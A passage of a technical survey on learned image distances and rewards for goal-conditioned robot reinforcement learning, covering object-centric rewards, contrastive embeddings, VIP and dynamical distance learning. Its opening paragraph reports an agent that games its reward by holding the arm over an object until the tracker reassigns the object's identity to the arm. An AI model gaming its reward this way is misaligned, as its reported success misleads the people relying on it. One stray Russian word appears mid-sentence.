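At first, Zadaianchuk and colleagues identified objects with the network's built-in tracker, which relied on the assumption that no two objects can be in the same place. The agent found a way to exploit this. It held the arm exactly over the object until the tracker transferred the object's identity to the arm, and then moved the arm to the goal. Matching objects by appearance in each frame prevented this.

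SMORL was clearly better than RIG and Skew-Fit at rearranging two objects from random starting positions, a task on which RIG showed no progress after a million time steps. On a simpler pushing task, it only matched the best of them. It also did much worse than an agent with access to the true positions. Because SMORL handles each object separately, it cannot plan for objects that get in each other's way.

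### The cost of an imperfect object distance

Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, compared all the objects at once. Their encoder describes an image as a set of particles, each with a position, a size and a vector for its appearance. The particles come in no fixed order, so the reward needs a distance between sets. The standard choice is the Chamfer distance, which matches every element of each set to its nearest neighbour in the other:

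D(X, Y) = (1/|X|) Σₓ min_y ‖x − y‖² + (1/|Y|) Σ_y minₓ ‖x − y‖²

If the distance used only positions, it would be zero even with the red and green cubes in each other's goal positions. Haramati and colleagues therefore match each particle to its nearest neighbour in appearance, then measure the distance between their positions. They also adjust the weights when several particles match the same one. A small classifier, trained on 20 images that took five minutes to label, removes the robot's particles beforehand.

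They trained the same agent on the same kind of images with two rewards, this one and one based on the cubes' true positions. In each test, the robot had to push every cube to its place, and each of the three training runs was tested on 400 random goals.

| Agent and reward | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Haramati and colleagues, true positions | 96.8% | 91.9% |
| Haramati and colleagues, Chamfer distance | 76.5% | 58.0% |
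| SMORL, one object at a time | 83.8% | 50.9% |

The drop from the first row to the second is due to the reward, and it grows with the number of cubes. Haramati and colleagues attribute it to noise in the particles and to occlusion, since the chance that at least one cube is hidden rises with each added cube. The failures are often partial. With three cubes and the Chamfer reward, 82% of the individual cubes still reached their places. SMORL's lead with two cubes may come from measuring only one object at a time. With three cubes the order reverses, but the results varied too much between training runs to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

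The first row also shows that distance-based rewards can work, although they failed on Andrychowicz and colleagues' simulated arm. Haramati and colleagues' reward from true positions is the negative of the average distance between each cube and its goal, and it works very well for pushing. The choice of goals for relabelling may partly explain the difference. When Nair and colleagues tried distance rewards with known positions, relabelling only with scenes from the same attempt often failed, while mixing in random goals gave reasonable results.

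Haramati and colleagues also tested an agent that received a single VAE latent for each camera view. It learned to push one cube but made no progress with two or more, even when its reward was computed from true positions. This is evidence against encoding a whole scene in one vector, whatever the reward, but not against training by reconstruction, because SMORL's object vectors, ROLL's object latents and the particles all come from networks trained to reconstruct images.

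These networks still give unreliable latents for anything absent from their training data. Haramati and colleagues found that their encoder replaced new colours with the closest ones from training, turning brown into green and orange into yellow. If the shading differed, the same cube could be encoded as one colour in the goal image and another in the current scene, and matching by appearance would then pair it with the wrong cube.

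## Do contrastive and pretrained embeddings give better distances?

An autoencoder can drop a small block from its embedding because the block covers few pixels. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to place matching images closer together than non-matching ones, without a decoder or pixel error. A block of 16 pixels can therefore affect the embedding as much as an arm of 600 if the block's position helps to distinguish matching images from non-matching ones.

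### The InfoNCE loss

A training example consists of an anchor image x, one matching image x⁺ (the positive) and several non-matching images xₖ⁻ (the negatives). A score s(x, y), such as minus the Euclidean distance, rises as two embeddings get closer. InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss, is

L = −ln [ exp s(x, x⁺) / (exp s(x, x⁺) + Σₖ exp s(x, xₖ⁻)) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from among the positive and the negatives. Suppose the positive lies at a distance of 2 from the anchor, and two negatives lie at 1 and 3. The three exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 0.050, so the probability is 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. If training moves the positive to 0.5 and the nearer negative to 2, the probability rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.27. At the original distances, training pushes the nearer negative away about seven times as hard as the farther one, because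 the push on each negative is proportional to its share of the sum of the exponentials.

The encoder tends to discard anything that differs within matched pairs, because it makes the positive harder to recognize. It keeps what separates positives from negatives. The negatives therefore matter too: if they all come from other rooms, the wallpaper is enough to find the positive, and the encoder has no need of the block. The loss is also close to zero once the positive is clearly nearest, so nothing here makes a scene ten steps away twice as far as one five steps away. (Some contrastive methods choose their pairs so that the scores do estimate temporal distance.)

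### Two cameras at one moment

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used two smartphones to film people pouring liquid, one showing the pourer's own view and the other moving around freely. The anchor and the positive were frames from the same moment, one from each phone. The negative came from another time in the anchor's video, so it often looked more like the anchor than the positive did. Because viewpoint and background differ between the anchor and the positive, the encoder learns to discard them and keep what changes over time, such as the tilt of the bottle.

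"Time-Contrastive Networks" mainly used a triplet loss instead of InfoNCE. The triplet loss requires the squared distance to the negative to exceed the squared distance to the positive by a fixed margin. The paper tested the embedding by taking each frame of one video, finding the frame with the nearest embedding in another video and measuring how far that frame was from the same stage of pouring. The average error was 18.8% of the video segment's length, compared with 28.1% for picking frames at random. A version trained on single videos, which matched frames up to 0.2 seconds apart, had an error of 25.8%. The viewpoint hardly changes in 0.2 seconds, so those pairs did little to train the encoder to ignore viewpoint.

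For the reward, they compared the robot's camera image at each step t with frame t of one video of a person pouring:

R = −a‖wₜ − vₜ‖² − b√(c + ‖wₜ − vₜ‖²)

Here wₜ and vₜ are the embeddings of the robot's image and the person's image, and a, b and c are constants. The squared term gives strong guidance far from the target, and the root term provides most of the guidance close to it. A real robot arm learned to pour beads consistently after ten rounds of ten attempts. It failed with every other embedding tested, including the single-camera version trained on the same videos.

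The video gave the robot a new target at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that distance to the last frame alone would have been enough. The encoder had also trained on about an hour of similar footage, a third of which showed robot arms. A second camera doesn't remove the arm from the distance, because both cameras record the arm's changing pose. In a test of what the embedding contained, a nearest-neighbour lookup misclassified whether a hand was touching the bottle in 7.8% of cases and whether the cup held any liquid in 31.5%.

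### A goal and the attempt to reach it

Another choice is to match each goal image with the image in which the agent ended up when it tried to reach that goal. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, built a method called DISCERN on this idea. After an attempt ends in the image s, a classifier has to pick the true goal g out of K decoys dₖ:

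q(g | s) = exp(β e(s)·e(g)) / [exp(β e(s)·e(g)) + Σₖ exp(β e(s)·e(dₖ))]

The embeddings e have length 1, so the products are cosine similarities, and β is a constant. The negative log of q is an InfoNCE loss. The agent receives max(0, e(s)·e(g)) at the end of the attempt and nothing before that. The policy and the encoder share one aim, since raising ln q raises a lower bound on the mutual information between goals and outcomes:

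I(g; s) ≥ H(g) + E[ln q(g | s)]

where H(g) is the entropy of the goals, which neither of them affects. Only features of the outcome that depend on the goal can help the classifier. In Seaquest, an Atari game with a submarine and fish, the fish swim where they like, so their final positions give no hint of which goal the agent had. DISCERN learned to put the submarine where the goal image showed it and ignored the fish. Warde-Farley and colleagues gave the same policy design and relabelling to agents whose rewards came from pixel distance, an autoencoder or an adversarial classifier. None of them reliably reached goals in Seaquest or in a second Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. On simulated control tasks with continuous movement, DISCERN beat these alternatives in several cases but not all.

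The weakness of this reward is that it depends on what the agent can already do. An untrained arm seldom moves the block, so the block's final position is little help in identifying the goal, and the encoder can discard that position. The arm then gets no reward for learning to move the block. The results are consistent with this concern. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. On another task, it matched the pose of a mechanical finger but not the spinning piece that the finger could only move indirectly. With a simulated manipulator, DISCERN and all the alternatives had negligible success at best.

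### The same stage in different videos

*Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) credits Dwibedi and colleagues (2019) with temporal cycle-consistency, which finds its own matches between videos of the same task. For a frame of a person lifting the block over the wall, the method finds the nearest embedding in a video of a robot doing the same, then finds the embedding nearest to that one in the person's video. Training penalizes the embedding when the второй lookup doesn't return to the original frame. It is likely to return there only if the embedding represents what the two frames share, the block above the wall, and leaves out whether a hand or a gripper holds it. Frame 25 of a 50-frame video may match frame 40 of an 80-frame one, so the distance reflects the stage of the task rather than the number of steps.

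XIRL, by Zakka and colleagues, trains an encoder with cycle-consistency on videos of differently built agents and rewards closeness to the average embedding of the videos' final frames. Davchev and colleagues used cycle-consistency to train an encoder on a robot's own demonstrations, for tasks such as plugging in an audio jack, and used distances between its embeddings to decide whether a relabelled goal counted as reached. They preferred it to a VAE because a VAE ignores the order of events. Cycle-consistency requires all the videos to show the same task, so a new task needs new videos.

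### Learning an embedding by planning in it

None of these losses uses the robot's recorded actions to shape the embedding, but the distributional planning network (DPN) of Yu and colleagues does. It trains on short recordings of random movement, each with a first image, a last image and the actions in between. The network encodes both images and starts from a random plan of actions. A learned model predicts where the plan leads in the embedding space, and gradient descent adjusts the plan to reduce the distance between that predicted endpoint and the last image's embedding. Training then adjusts the encoder so that planning to reduce this distance produces actions closer to the recorded ones.

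This works without demonstrations because any sequence of actions, however aimless, is a correct way to reach the place where it ended. Many other sequences lead there too, and averaging them could give a plan that leads nowhere. The network therefore has random inputs that let it produce different plans for the same pair of images. After training, Yu and colleagues kept only the encoder and used

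r = −exp(ℓ)

as the reward. Here ℓ is the Huber loss between the current and goal embeddings, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones.

The DPN paper compared DPN with an inverse model, a network that predicts the actions directly from the two images. An inverse model can ignore objects, because the arm's movement is often enough to work out the actions. The same objection seems to apply to DPN, since nothing in its loss obviously forces the encoder to keep information about objects. The evidence that it does so comes from an experiment on a simulated rope-shaping task. The inverse model's distance and a VAE's both fell to about zero when the gripper reached its position in the goal image without touching the rope. DPN's distance fell only when the rope took the right shape, and it was the only reward that led to successful learning.

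Yu and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of random movement for each task on a real Fetch robot, which took about a day. DPN and the inverse model did about equally well at moving the gripper to a pictured position, and a VAE did much worse. For pushing a stuffed animal past a distractor, the robot practised for about 400 episodes with each reward. It pushed the toy to its goal with DPN but got no farther than the middle of the table with the inverse model. The inverse model's distance was already small at the start, so the robot got a good reward for doing nothing. Each policy had only three test runs, so this explanation is more convincing than the scores.

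### How VIP makes a distance act as a value

All these encoders learned from footage of the task or of the robot itself. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method for training one encoder to supply rewards for tasks and robots that were not in its training data. VIP learns from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people's everyday activities.

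They treat the last frame of a clip as the goal g and give a reward of −1 for every step before it, so the best possible value of a frame is minus the discounted number of steps left. VIP has no separate network for the value. It sets the value equal to minus the embedding distance:

V(o; g) = −D(o), where D(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The Bellman equation for a frame o and the next frame o′ becomes

D(o) = 1 + γD(o′)

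With VIP's discount of 0.98, a frame one step from the goal should lie at a distance of 1, a frame 10 steps away at 9.1, and a frame 50 steps away at 31.8. The distance never exceeds 50, so it barely changes from one step to the next when the goal is several hundred steps away.

Learning a value function normally requires actions, which videos don't record. Ma and colleagues start from the problem of finding the best policy for the person in the video, with a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour. They then switch to its Fenchel dual, an equivalent problem that contains the value function but no actions. After some simplification, the loss is

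L = (1 − γ) E[D(o₀)] + ln E[exp(1 + γD(o′) − D(o))]

where o₀ is the first frame. (This follows the paper's pseudocode. Its printed equation has the opposite signs on the two distances inside the exponential.) The first term pulls the first frame toward the goal, and the second grows when a frame isn't a full step farther from the goal than the next one.

For a 50-step clip, distances that satisfy the Bellman equation exactly give a loss of 0.02 × 31.8, or 0.64, while mapping all frames to one point would give a loss of 1. Doubling the exact distances would lower the loss to 0.27, so the loss doesn't determine the scale of the distances. The doubled distances still form a value function, but for a reward of −2 per step instead of −1.

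VIP reverses the usual time-contrastive scheme by pulling together the embeddings of the two frames farthest apart in time and spreading out the ones in between, step by step. In a small test on demonstrations of opening a door, the distance from a single-camera time-contrastive embedding had many local minima, while VIP's declined smoothly.

The derivation assumes that the person in the video took a near-optimal route, so a detour would count as distance. VIP's distance is also symmetric, even though knocking a block off a table is much easier than putting it back.

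### Pretrained features as rewards

Ma and colleagues compared VIP with four other encoders, none of which trained on the test tasks. R3M learned from the same videos as VIP, using a time-contrastive loss and text descriptions. CLIP learned to match web images with their captions. MoCo learned with a contrastive loss on photographs from ImageNet, a standard recognition dataset, and a ResNet-50 network learned to classify the same photographs.

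The simulated tests covered 12 kitchen tasks, each from three cameras. A planner tried action sequences in the simulator itself, which avoided prediction errors, and chose those that ended closest to the goal image in the embedding. VIP completed about 30% of the tasks when the gripper started near the object. A larger search raised this to 44% but lowered the success rates of several other encoders, presumably because it found more scenes that their embeddings wrongly placed close to the goal. When the gripper started far away, only VIP made real progress.

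MoCo and a masked autoencoder (which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image) also made poor rewards after training on Ego4D, so the videos alone don't explain the difference. The step relation explains part of it, because a simpler loss that only penalizes squared errors in the Bellman equation beat all the earlier encoders from the near start. From the far start, though, that loss fell far behind VIP.

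On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used the embedding distance to weight recorded actions for imitation. Actions that reduced the distance to the goal got more weight, whereas plain imitation weights every action equally. The team collected 20 demonstrations per task, except for the drawer task, which had 10 demonstrations and 20 failures. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| Task | VIP, plain | VIP, weighted | R3M, plain | R3M, weighted |
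|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Only the weights changed within each encoder, so the gains come from the reward. The gain of 70 percentage points on the towel is hard to attribute to chance, even with ten trials. But the distance only had to pick out useful moments in recordings that were mostly successful already, which is easier than guiding a robot that has never folded a towel. The goal was also the average embedding of the final frames of all the demonstrations, not a single photograph.

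LIV, a later model, extends VIP's approach to handle goals given in words. DINO, an image encoder trained without labels, also provides distances, mainly for planners to minimize.

### Do good recognition features make good rewards?

The encoder that describes images best may not be the one that measures distance best. Ma and colleagues tested this by using each encoder only as the input to an imitation policy, with no reward. They also measured how often the distance to the final frame rose from one frame to the next in their real robot recordings.

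| Encoder | Success in imitation | Steps on which distance rose |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 55.9% | 32.3% |
| VIP | 53.6% | 24.3% |
| MoCo | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| CLIP | 44.3% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.8% | 36.6% |

R3M was slightly better than VIP as an input but much worse as a reward, so an embedding that makes a good input doesn't reliably make a good reward. A starker example comes from Sermanet and colleagues' pouring videos, where features from a network trained to recognize ImageNet objects had an alignment error of 29.8%, slightly worse than picking frames at random.

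The matched pairs suggest why. A caption such as "a block on a table" is true on both sides of the wall, so CLIP's training does little to make it encode which side the block is on. Similarly, a network trained to name objects should give the same answer wherever they are. A policy can still use weak information about the block's position because it learns how to weight the features, but a fixed distance adds up all the features without reweighting them, so differences in the others hide that information. Even VIP's distance rose on about a quarter of the steps, so a reward based on every small change would often have the wrong sign.

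### New cameras and new scenes

VIP's kitchen tests used three cameras, but the goal image always came from the same camera as the robot's current view. The choice of camera still mattered when Ma and colleagues compared VIP's rewards with hand-designed ones based on the true positions of the robot and objects. The two correlated strongly from at least one camera in 8 of the 12 tasks, and from no camera in the other four. Time-contrastive networks were the only method here that explicitly learned to ignore the viewpoint, and they did so for one task at a time.

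Pretraining on more varied images has not solved the problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, still list changes in viewpoint, the robot's body, object appearance and scene layout as things that can disrupt a reward based on a goal image. They regard the raw scores of frozen models such as CLIP as a rough semantic guide that often needs normalizing or thresholding before it can serve as a reward. This is a judgement from reviewing the literature, and they do not measure how much a given camera change affects the reward.

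Pretrained features can give misleading distances even when the camera doesn't move, as they did in Sakib and colleagues' comparison of misplaced hands and objects (2026) and in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's two rooms (2026). A goal photograph taken from a new angle would add further error.

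## How can a network learn the number of steps between two images?

A recorded trajectory shows how many steps the robot took to get from any frame to any later one. If the block is on the near side of the wall in frame 12 and at its goal in frame 52, the trip took 40 steps. Step-count regression uses many such pairs to train a network that takes both images and predicts the number of steps between them. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the difference between the frame numbers is the answer.

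A step count weights each part of a scene by how long it takes to change, instead of by how many pixels it covers. Suppose the arm needs 5 steps to return to its pose in the goal image and the block needs 40 to reach its goal. A misplaced block then counts eight times as much as a misplaced arm, whereas in the pixel sum the arm outweighed the block by 300 to 8. A network whose features leave out the block can't predict these step counts well, so the training loss favours features that show where the block is.

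### Dynamical distance learning

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used step-count regression to produce rewards. Their method, DDL, defines the distance from a state s to a goal g under a particular policy:

d(s, g) = E[ j − i | sᵢ = s, sⱼ = g, j ≥ i ]

Here sᵢ is the state at step i. The average covers only those trajectories in which the policy visits s and then, in the same episode, visits g. (The full definition allows for a discount and for steps with different costs, but in practice they used no discount and a cost of 1 per step.)

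To train the network D, DDL picks a random frame i from an episode, then a random frame j between i and the end of the episode, and minimizes

L = ½ E[(D(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²]

A single episode of 200 steps contains 20,100 pairs of different frames. As with relabelling, failed attempts are as useful as successful ones. D depends on the order of the two images, so unlike VIP's distance, it can differ between a trip and its reverse. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead uses a symmetric distance, defined as half the expected length of a round trip.

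DDL alternates between fitting the distance D and improving the policy. The robot runs its current policy for an episode and stores the recording. DDL then updates D on recent recordings and chooses a goal from the states the robot has recently visited. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, updates the policy with −D(s, g) as the reward at every step.

The recordings must be recent because the distance describes the policy that made the trips. An early policy may take 100 steps before it moves the block, and using its recordings after the robot had learned to reach the goal in 40 would overestimate the distance. Soft actor-critic can train the policy on old experience, so only the distance needs recent data, but Hartikainen and colleagues still name this as one of DDL's main limitations. LEXA, a later agent, fits its distance to trajectories generated by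 a world model.

The network's predictions are unreliable for scenes unlike its training data, so a person can't use a photograph of an outcome the robot has never come near as the goal. Instead, the person picks the goal from the final states of a few recent episodes, choosing the one closest to the desired result. The robot acts at random in the last tenth of each episode, which lets it discover states slightly beyond the current goal. The person can then pick one of those as the next goal.

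### The average trip and the shortest trip

Suppose that half of the recorded trips from one scene to another take 4 steps and half take 20. If the network predicts m, its average squared error is

½(m − 4)² + ½(m − 20)²

The mean squared error is 128 if the network predicts 4 steps and reaches its minimum, 64, if it predicts 12. A network trained by regression therefore predicts 12, although the robot can make the trip in 4 steps and no recorded trip took 12.

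For DDL, this is partly intended. If the policy improves until it always takes the short route, the new recordings contain only 4-step trips and the average drops to 4. If the set of recordings is fixed, the average stays at 12. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) also distinguishes the distance under the policy that collected the data, which this kind of method often estimates, from the distance under the best policy.

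The network can distinguish the two kinds of trip if it predicts a probability for each range of step counts instead of a single number. In *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort pairs of states into such ranges, or bins, using cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. In their example, for trajectories of up to 50 steps, the first bin covers 1 step, the second covers 2 to 5, and the later bins end at 11, 21 and 50. The bins widen because short gaps are much more common in a recording than long ones, so bins of equal width would be unbalanced. Prakash and colleagues report better results with the widening bins but give no figures for the comparison.

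They used the predictions to choose practice goals, not as a reward. At the start of each episode, their program picked a goal from the farthest bin, so the goals became harder as the agent's range grew. In four simulated tasks the agent generally learned faster than with random goals, but in most of them its final performance was no better.

In the example with 4 and 20 steps, the bins would show two peaks of equal height. Hejna, Gao and Sadigh (2023), in *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data*, extract an estimate of the shortest trip from such a distribution with a soft minimum:

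d̂ = −α ln E[exp(−k/α)]

where k is the number of steps and the constant α sets how closely the result approaches the true minimum. With one bin per step, the example gives 4.7 for α = 1 and 7.3 for α = 5, and the result rises toward the average of 12 as α grows.

A strict minimum, meaning the smallest step count with any probability, would be unreliable because a trained classifier gives almost every bin some small probability. If the network wrongly assigns 1% to a one-step trip, the strict minimum becomes 1, but the soft minimum with α = 1 only falls from 4.7 to 4.4.

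Hejna and colleagues used the estimate to weight recorded actions for imitation, as Ma and colleagues did with VIP's distance. The weighting beat plain imitation on 23 of 27 datasets. On 6 of the 8 datasets with images, it also beat the best of the methods that learn a goal-conditioned value function from recordings. Their analysis assumes that an action always has the same effect. If a trip randomly took either 4 or 20 steps, an estimate of 4.7 would describe a lucky trip that no policy could reliably repeat.

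### Trips that are longer than an episode

Regression can also miss the long trips altogether. Suppose half the trips take 10 steps and half take 150, but every episode stops after 100. No recording contains a complete 150-step trip, so the network trains only on the 10-step trips and predicts 10 instead of the true average of 80.

Long trips that would fit into an episode are also underrepresented. In an episode of 100 steps, a 10-step trip can begin at about 90 times and still finish, while a 60-step trip can begin at only about 40. If both lengths are equally common and every recorded pair counts equally, the network learns an average of about 25 instead of 35. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that short episodes bias the distance toward zero, but they did not find this a major limitation in practice because the bias shrinks as the goal gets closer.

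Repeated visits have the opposite effect, because the definition counts every later visit to the goal, not only the first. If the robot leaves the block at its goal and keeps still for the last 20 steps, the frames from those steps all look the same, but they are between 0 and 20 steps apart. With DDL's method of picking pairs, these gaps average 5, so the network learns a distance of 5 from the goal to itself. For a scene 10 steps before the block arrives, the counts run from 10 to 30 and average 20. The order of the two scenes is still correct, but a robot that used the number as a count of remaining steps would overestimate them, and a robot that waited for zero before stopping would not stop at the goal.

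### Trips that never arrive

DDL averages only over trips that reached the goal, so its distance doesn't include the risk of never getting there. Hartikainen and colleagues show this with two routes. One passes through a single intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise ends in a state it can never leave. The other passes through two intermediate states and always reaches the goal.

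For the robot arm, the risky route might run along the edge of the table, where the block can fall to the floor. Every recorded trip along the edge that reached the goal took 2 steps, so its length is 2 even if the block falls 99 times out of 100. The safe route has a length of 3, so an agent that greedily moves to the state with the smallest distance to the goal will always push the block along the edge.

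Hartikainen and colleagues therefore made the distance a reward instead of letting the agent minimize it directly. The policy minimizes the sum of the distances at all the states it passes through:

C = E[ Σₜ γᵗ D(sₜ, g) ]

They expected this to discourage risk, because an agent that ends up far from the goal receives a penalty for that distance at every later step.

Their appendix sets out to prove that the agent will then prefer the safe route, but the proof does not cover the example. It replaces D with the expected number of steps still to come, whether or not the agent arrives. The sum of the distances then works out as

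C = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) c(sₜ) ]

where c is 1 in most states but 0 in the goal and in any other state that ends the episode. The first step therefore costs 1, the second costs 2 and the third costs 3. Ignoring the discount, the safe route costs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The risky route costs 1 + 2 = 3 whether the block arrives or falls, because the dead end is free. By the appendix's own formula, the agent should take the risky route whatever the value of p. The appendix then assumes that the agent always reaches the goal, which leaves out the very case that the example was meant to illustrate.

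The argument would work if the dead end carried a penalty of 1 per step, like any other state. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty would be 5.9 for the safe route and 3 plus about 10,000 times the chance of a fall for the risky one. The agent would push the block along the edge only if the chance of a fall were below about 3 in 10,000.

DDL can't learn that cost from its data, because no recording leads from the dead end to the goal, so no training pair has the dead end as its first state and the goal as its second. The network still outputs some number u for a block on the floor, but it is a guess based on other scenes. Leaving out the discount and the starting state that both routes share, the safe route costs 2 + 1 = 3. The risky one costs 1, plus nu if the block falls with n steps left in the episode. The safe route is cheaper if

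(1 − p) · n · u > 2

With an even chance of a fall and 50 steps left, u only has to exceed 0.08, so DDL may well avoid the edge in practice as long as the episode continues after the fall. If the fall ends the episode, n is zero and the risky route scores better for any p.

The argument holds when the robot can recover from a setback. If it can get a fallen block to the goal in 50 steps, and episodes are long enough to record this, the distances include the delay. If the block has an even chance of falling, the distance from the edge to the goal rises from 1 to 26. The sum of distances penalizes the delay even more, because the 50 steps after a fall add 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 to it.

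*Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) argues against estimating the step count when the agent may never reach the goal, because the expected number of steps can then be infinite. It proposes estimating, for each number of steps t, the probability of reaching the goal after exactly t steps. If the block falls nine times out of ten, the edge has a probability of 0.1 for t = 1 and zero for every other t. The first state of the safe route has a probability of 1 for t = 2. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the 0.9 missing from the edge's total is the probability that the block falls.

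Akella tested both kinds of estimate on simulated goal-reaching tasks, some with images. Choosing actions by regressed distance failed on almost all the tasks, while his method achieved good success rates on all of them. This is evidence against greedily minimizing a regressed distance, but the comparison doesn't test the summed reward that DDL uses. He also found that his method, which maximizes the probability of arriving, gives the agent little incentive to arrive sooner.

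### Summed distances without chance

The summed distance is much better justified when actions always have the same effect. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that DDL's loop then arrives at the shortest route, even though the route with the smallest sum of distances need not be the shortest. In each round, the new policy takes no more steps to the goal from any state than the old one did. If the number of steps stays the same from every state, every route is already the shortest possible.

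The improvement starts at the states closest to the goal from which the old policy still makes a detour. One correct step from such a state leads to a state from which the old policy already takes the shortest route. The distances along this path fall by one at every step, and no other path has a smaller sum of distances, so the new policy takes the correct step. In the next round, the same reasoning applies to states one step farther out, so the improvement spreads outward from the goal.

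The proof assumes that the distances are exact for every state, that the goal ends the episode, and that each round finds the best policy for its reward. A network trained only on its own policy's recent episodes will not give exact distances for every state, because it has little data on states that the policy rarely visits.

In a deterministic environment with exact distances, greedily minimizing the distance should also improve the policy. But when Hartikainen and colleagues tried greedy minimization on a simulated version of their robot task, in which a hand has to turn a valve, the agent failed to learn. They write that they "do not fully understand" why summing the distances worked better in their simulations, all of which were deterministic.

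Errors in the network's predictions may be part of the reason, although the paper does not test this. A correct step reduces the true distance by only 1, so an error of two steps in either prediction can reverse a greedy choice. Summing the distances along each route makes the difference between routes much larger. The distances along a 4-step route sum to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, and those along a 20-step route sum to 210, so errors of a step or two in each prediction would hardly affect the comparison.

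### Turning a valve with ten choices

In the main experiment, a real robot hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. The hand learned from colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Every 10,000 time steps, a person saw the final images of the ten most recent episodes, along with the current goal, and picked the one closest to the desired result. The person made ten choices in the first four hours. After eight hours of practice, the hand could turn the valve to the target angle.

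Hartikainen and colleagues compared DDL with a hand-designed reward based on the true state of the task and with a classifier that had learned to recognize success from 20 example images. All three brought the valve about equally close to its target. For the classifier, someone had to arrange the finished scene and photograph it beforehand, whereas DDL needed only ten clicks.

The result shows that a learned step count can guide a real robot from images alone. It does not show how much the learned distance contributed, because the person also moved the goal forward as the hand improved, each time choosing a state the hand had already reached. A robot given a single distant goal image would not have this help.

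Hartikainen and colleagues used the simulated valve for a closer comparison. They gave the agent either an image or the positions of the joints and valve, and varied how it learned or used the distance.

| Method | From positions | From images |
|---|---|---|
| DDL, regression and summed distances | Learned | Learned |
| Regression, greedy minimization | Failed | Failed |
| Distance learned by bootstrapping | Failed | Failed |
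| Reward of −1 per step, with relabelling | Learned | Failed |

In the third row, the network learned the distance by bootstrapping from its own estimate for the next state, instead of by regression on complete recorded trips. Its failure suggests that regression is more stable, but doesn't show that bootstrapping is unsuitable for image goals. DDL also relies on bootstrapping, because soft actor-critic learns its value function that way. The relabelling method in the last row bootstraps too, and it learned from positions. The comparison also covers only one task and a 2019 version of each method. Its clearest result is that the reward that varied with distance in the first row made it possible to learn from images, while the flat −1 in the last row did not.

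DDL also did well in simulated running, hopping and balancing tasks. With 100 choices by a simulated person for each movement task, it learned faster and performed better than an earlier method with 750, except at hopping on one leg. The earlier method also used a learning algorithm that generally needs more practice, so the distance does not explain all of the difference. In a version without these choices, the agent took the farthest state it knew as its next goal. It learned to run and to balance a pole, though Hartikainen and colleagues point out that this approach favours tasks in which success means getting far from the start.

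### Pairs that no recording contains

Hartikainen and colleagues found that the learned distance accounted for the walls in a simple maze, where the network received the robot's position instead of an image. The robot began each episode at a random place and practised reaching one fixed goal, so its recordings contained trips to that goal from all over the maze. Recordings made without a goal may cover far fewer of the relevant start and goal pairs. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze in which an agent moved at random for 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps each. Only 14% of the start and goal pairs occurred together in any trajectory. Step-count regression has no examples of the other pairs, so the network has to extrapolate.

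Adding up shorter distances is an unreliable way to fill these gaps when the distances are averages over recorded trips. Suppose that one trip in ten goes from s to g in 2 steps by way of w, and the rest take 20 steps by another route. The distances from s to w and from w to g are both 1, but the average distance from s to g is 18.2. This violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a direct distance never exceed the distance by way of a third point. The sum, 2, is the better estimate of how far away the goal is if the robot can choose to go through w, but it is far too low if chance decides the route. In *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier temporal distances fail to find new shortest paths because they violate this inequality. Their own distance, constructed from the probabilities of reaching a state, satisfies it even when chance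 is involved.

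## Can a temporal distance be learned from data that never took the best route?

Suppose the robot has made only two recordings, each two steps long. In the first, the scene changes from A to B to C, and in the second from D to B to E. The robot could get from A to E in two steps by following the first recording as far as B and then switching to the second. Researchers call this stitching. But neither recording contains both A and E, so step-count regression can only extrapolate the number of steps between them.

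Bootstrapping can find the two-step route because it needs only single steps. It applies the rule

d(s, g) = 1 + min d(s′, g)

where s′ ranges over the scenes that one recorded step from s leads to, and d(g, g) = 0. Take E as the goal, and start every other distance at a ceiling of 50. B has recorded steps to C and to E, so in the first pass its distance becomes the smaller of 1 + 50 and 1 + 0, which is 1. A leads only to B, whose old distance was 50, so A stays at the ceiling. In the second pass, A's distance becomes 1 + 1 = 2, and so does D's. C keeps its 50 because no recorded step leaves it.

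### How the errors build up

A table of five scenes can hold exact values, but a network that estimates distances from images makes errors, and the rule copies them from one scene to the next. Suppose every scene has three equally good actions, and the network's estimates for them are off by −1, 0 and +1 step. Taking the minimum always selects the estimate that is one step too low, which cancels the 1 that the rule adds. The estimated distance then stops growing, so a scene 30 steps from the goal gets no higher an estimate than one right beside the goal. Real errors are less regular, but taking the minimum still tends to select underestimates. With a fixed set of recordings, the minimum may also come from an action that the robot never tried in that scene, and no data will correct the estimate.

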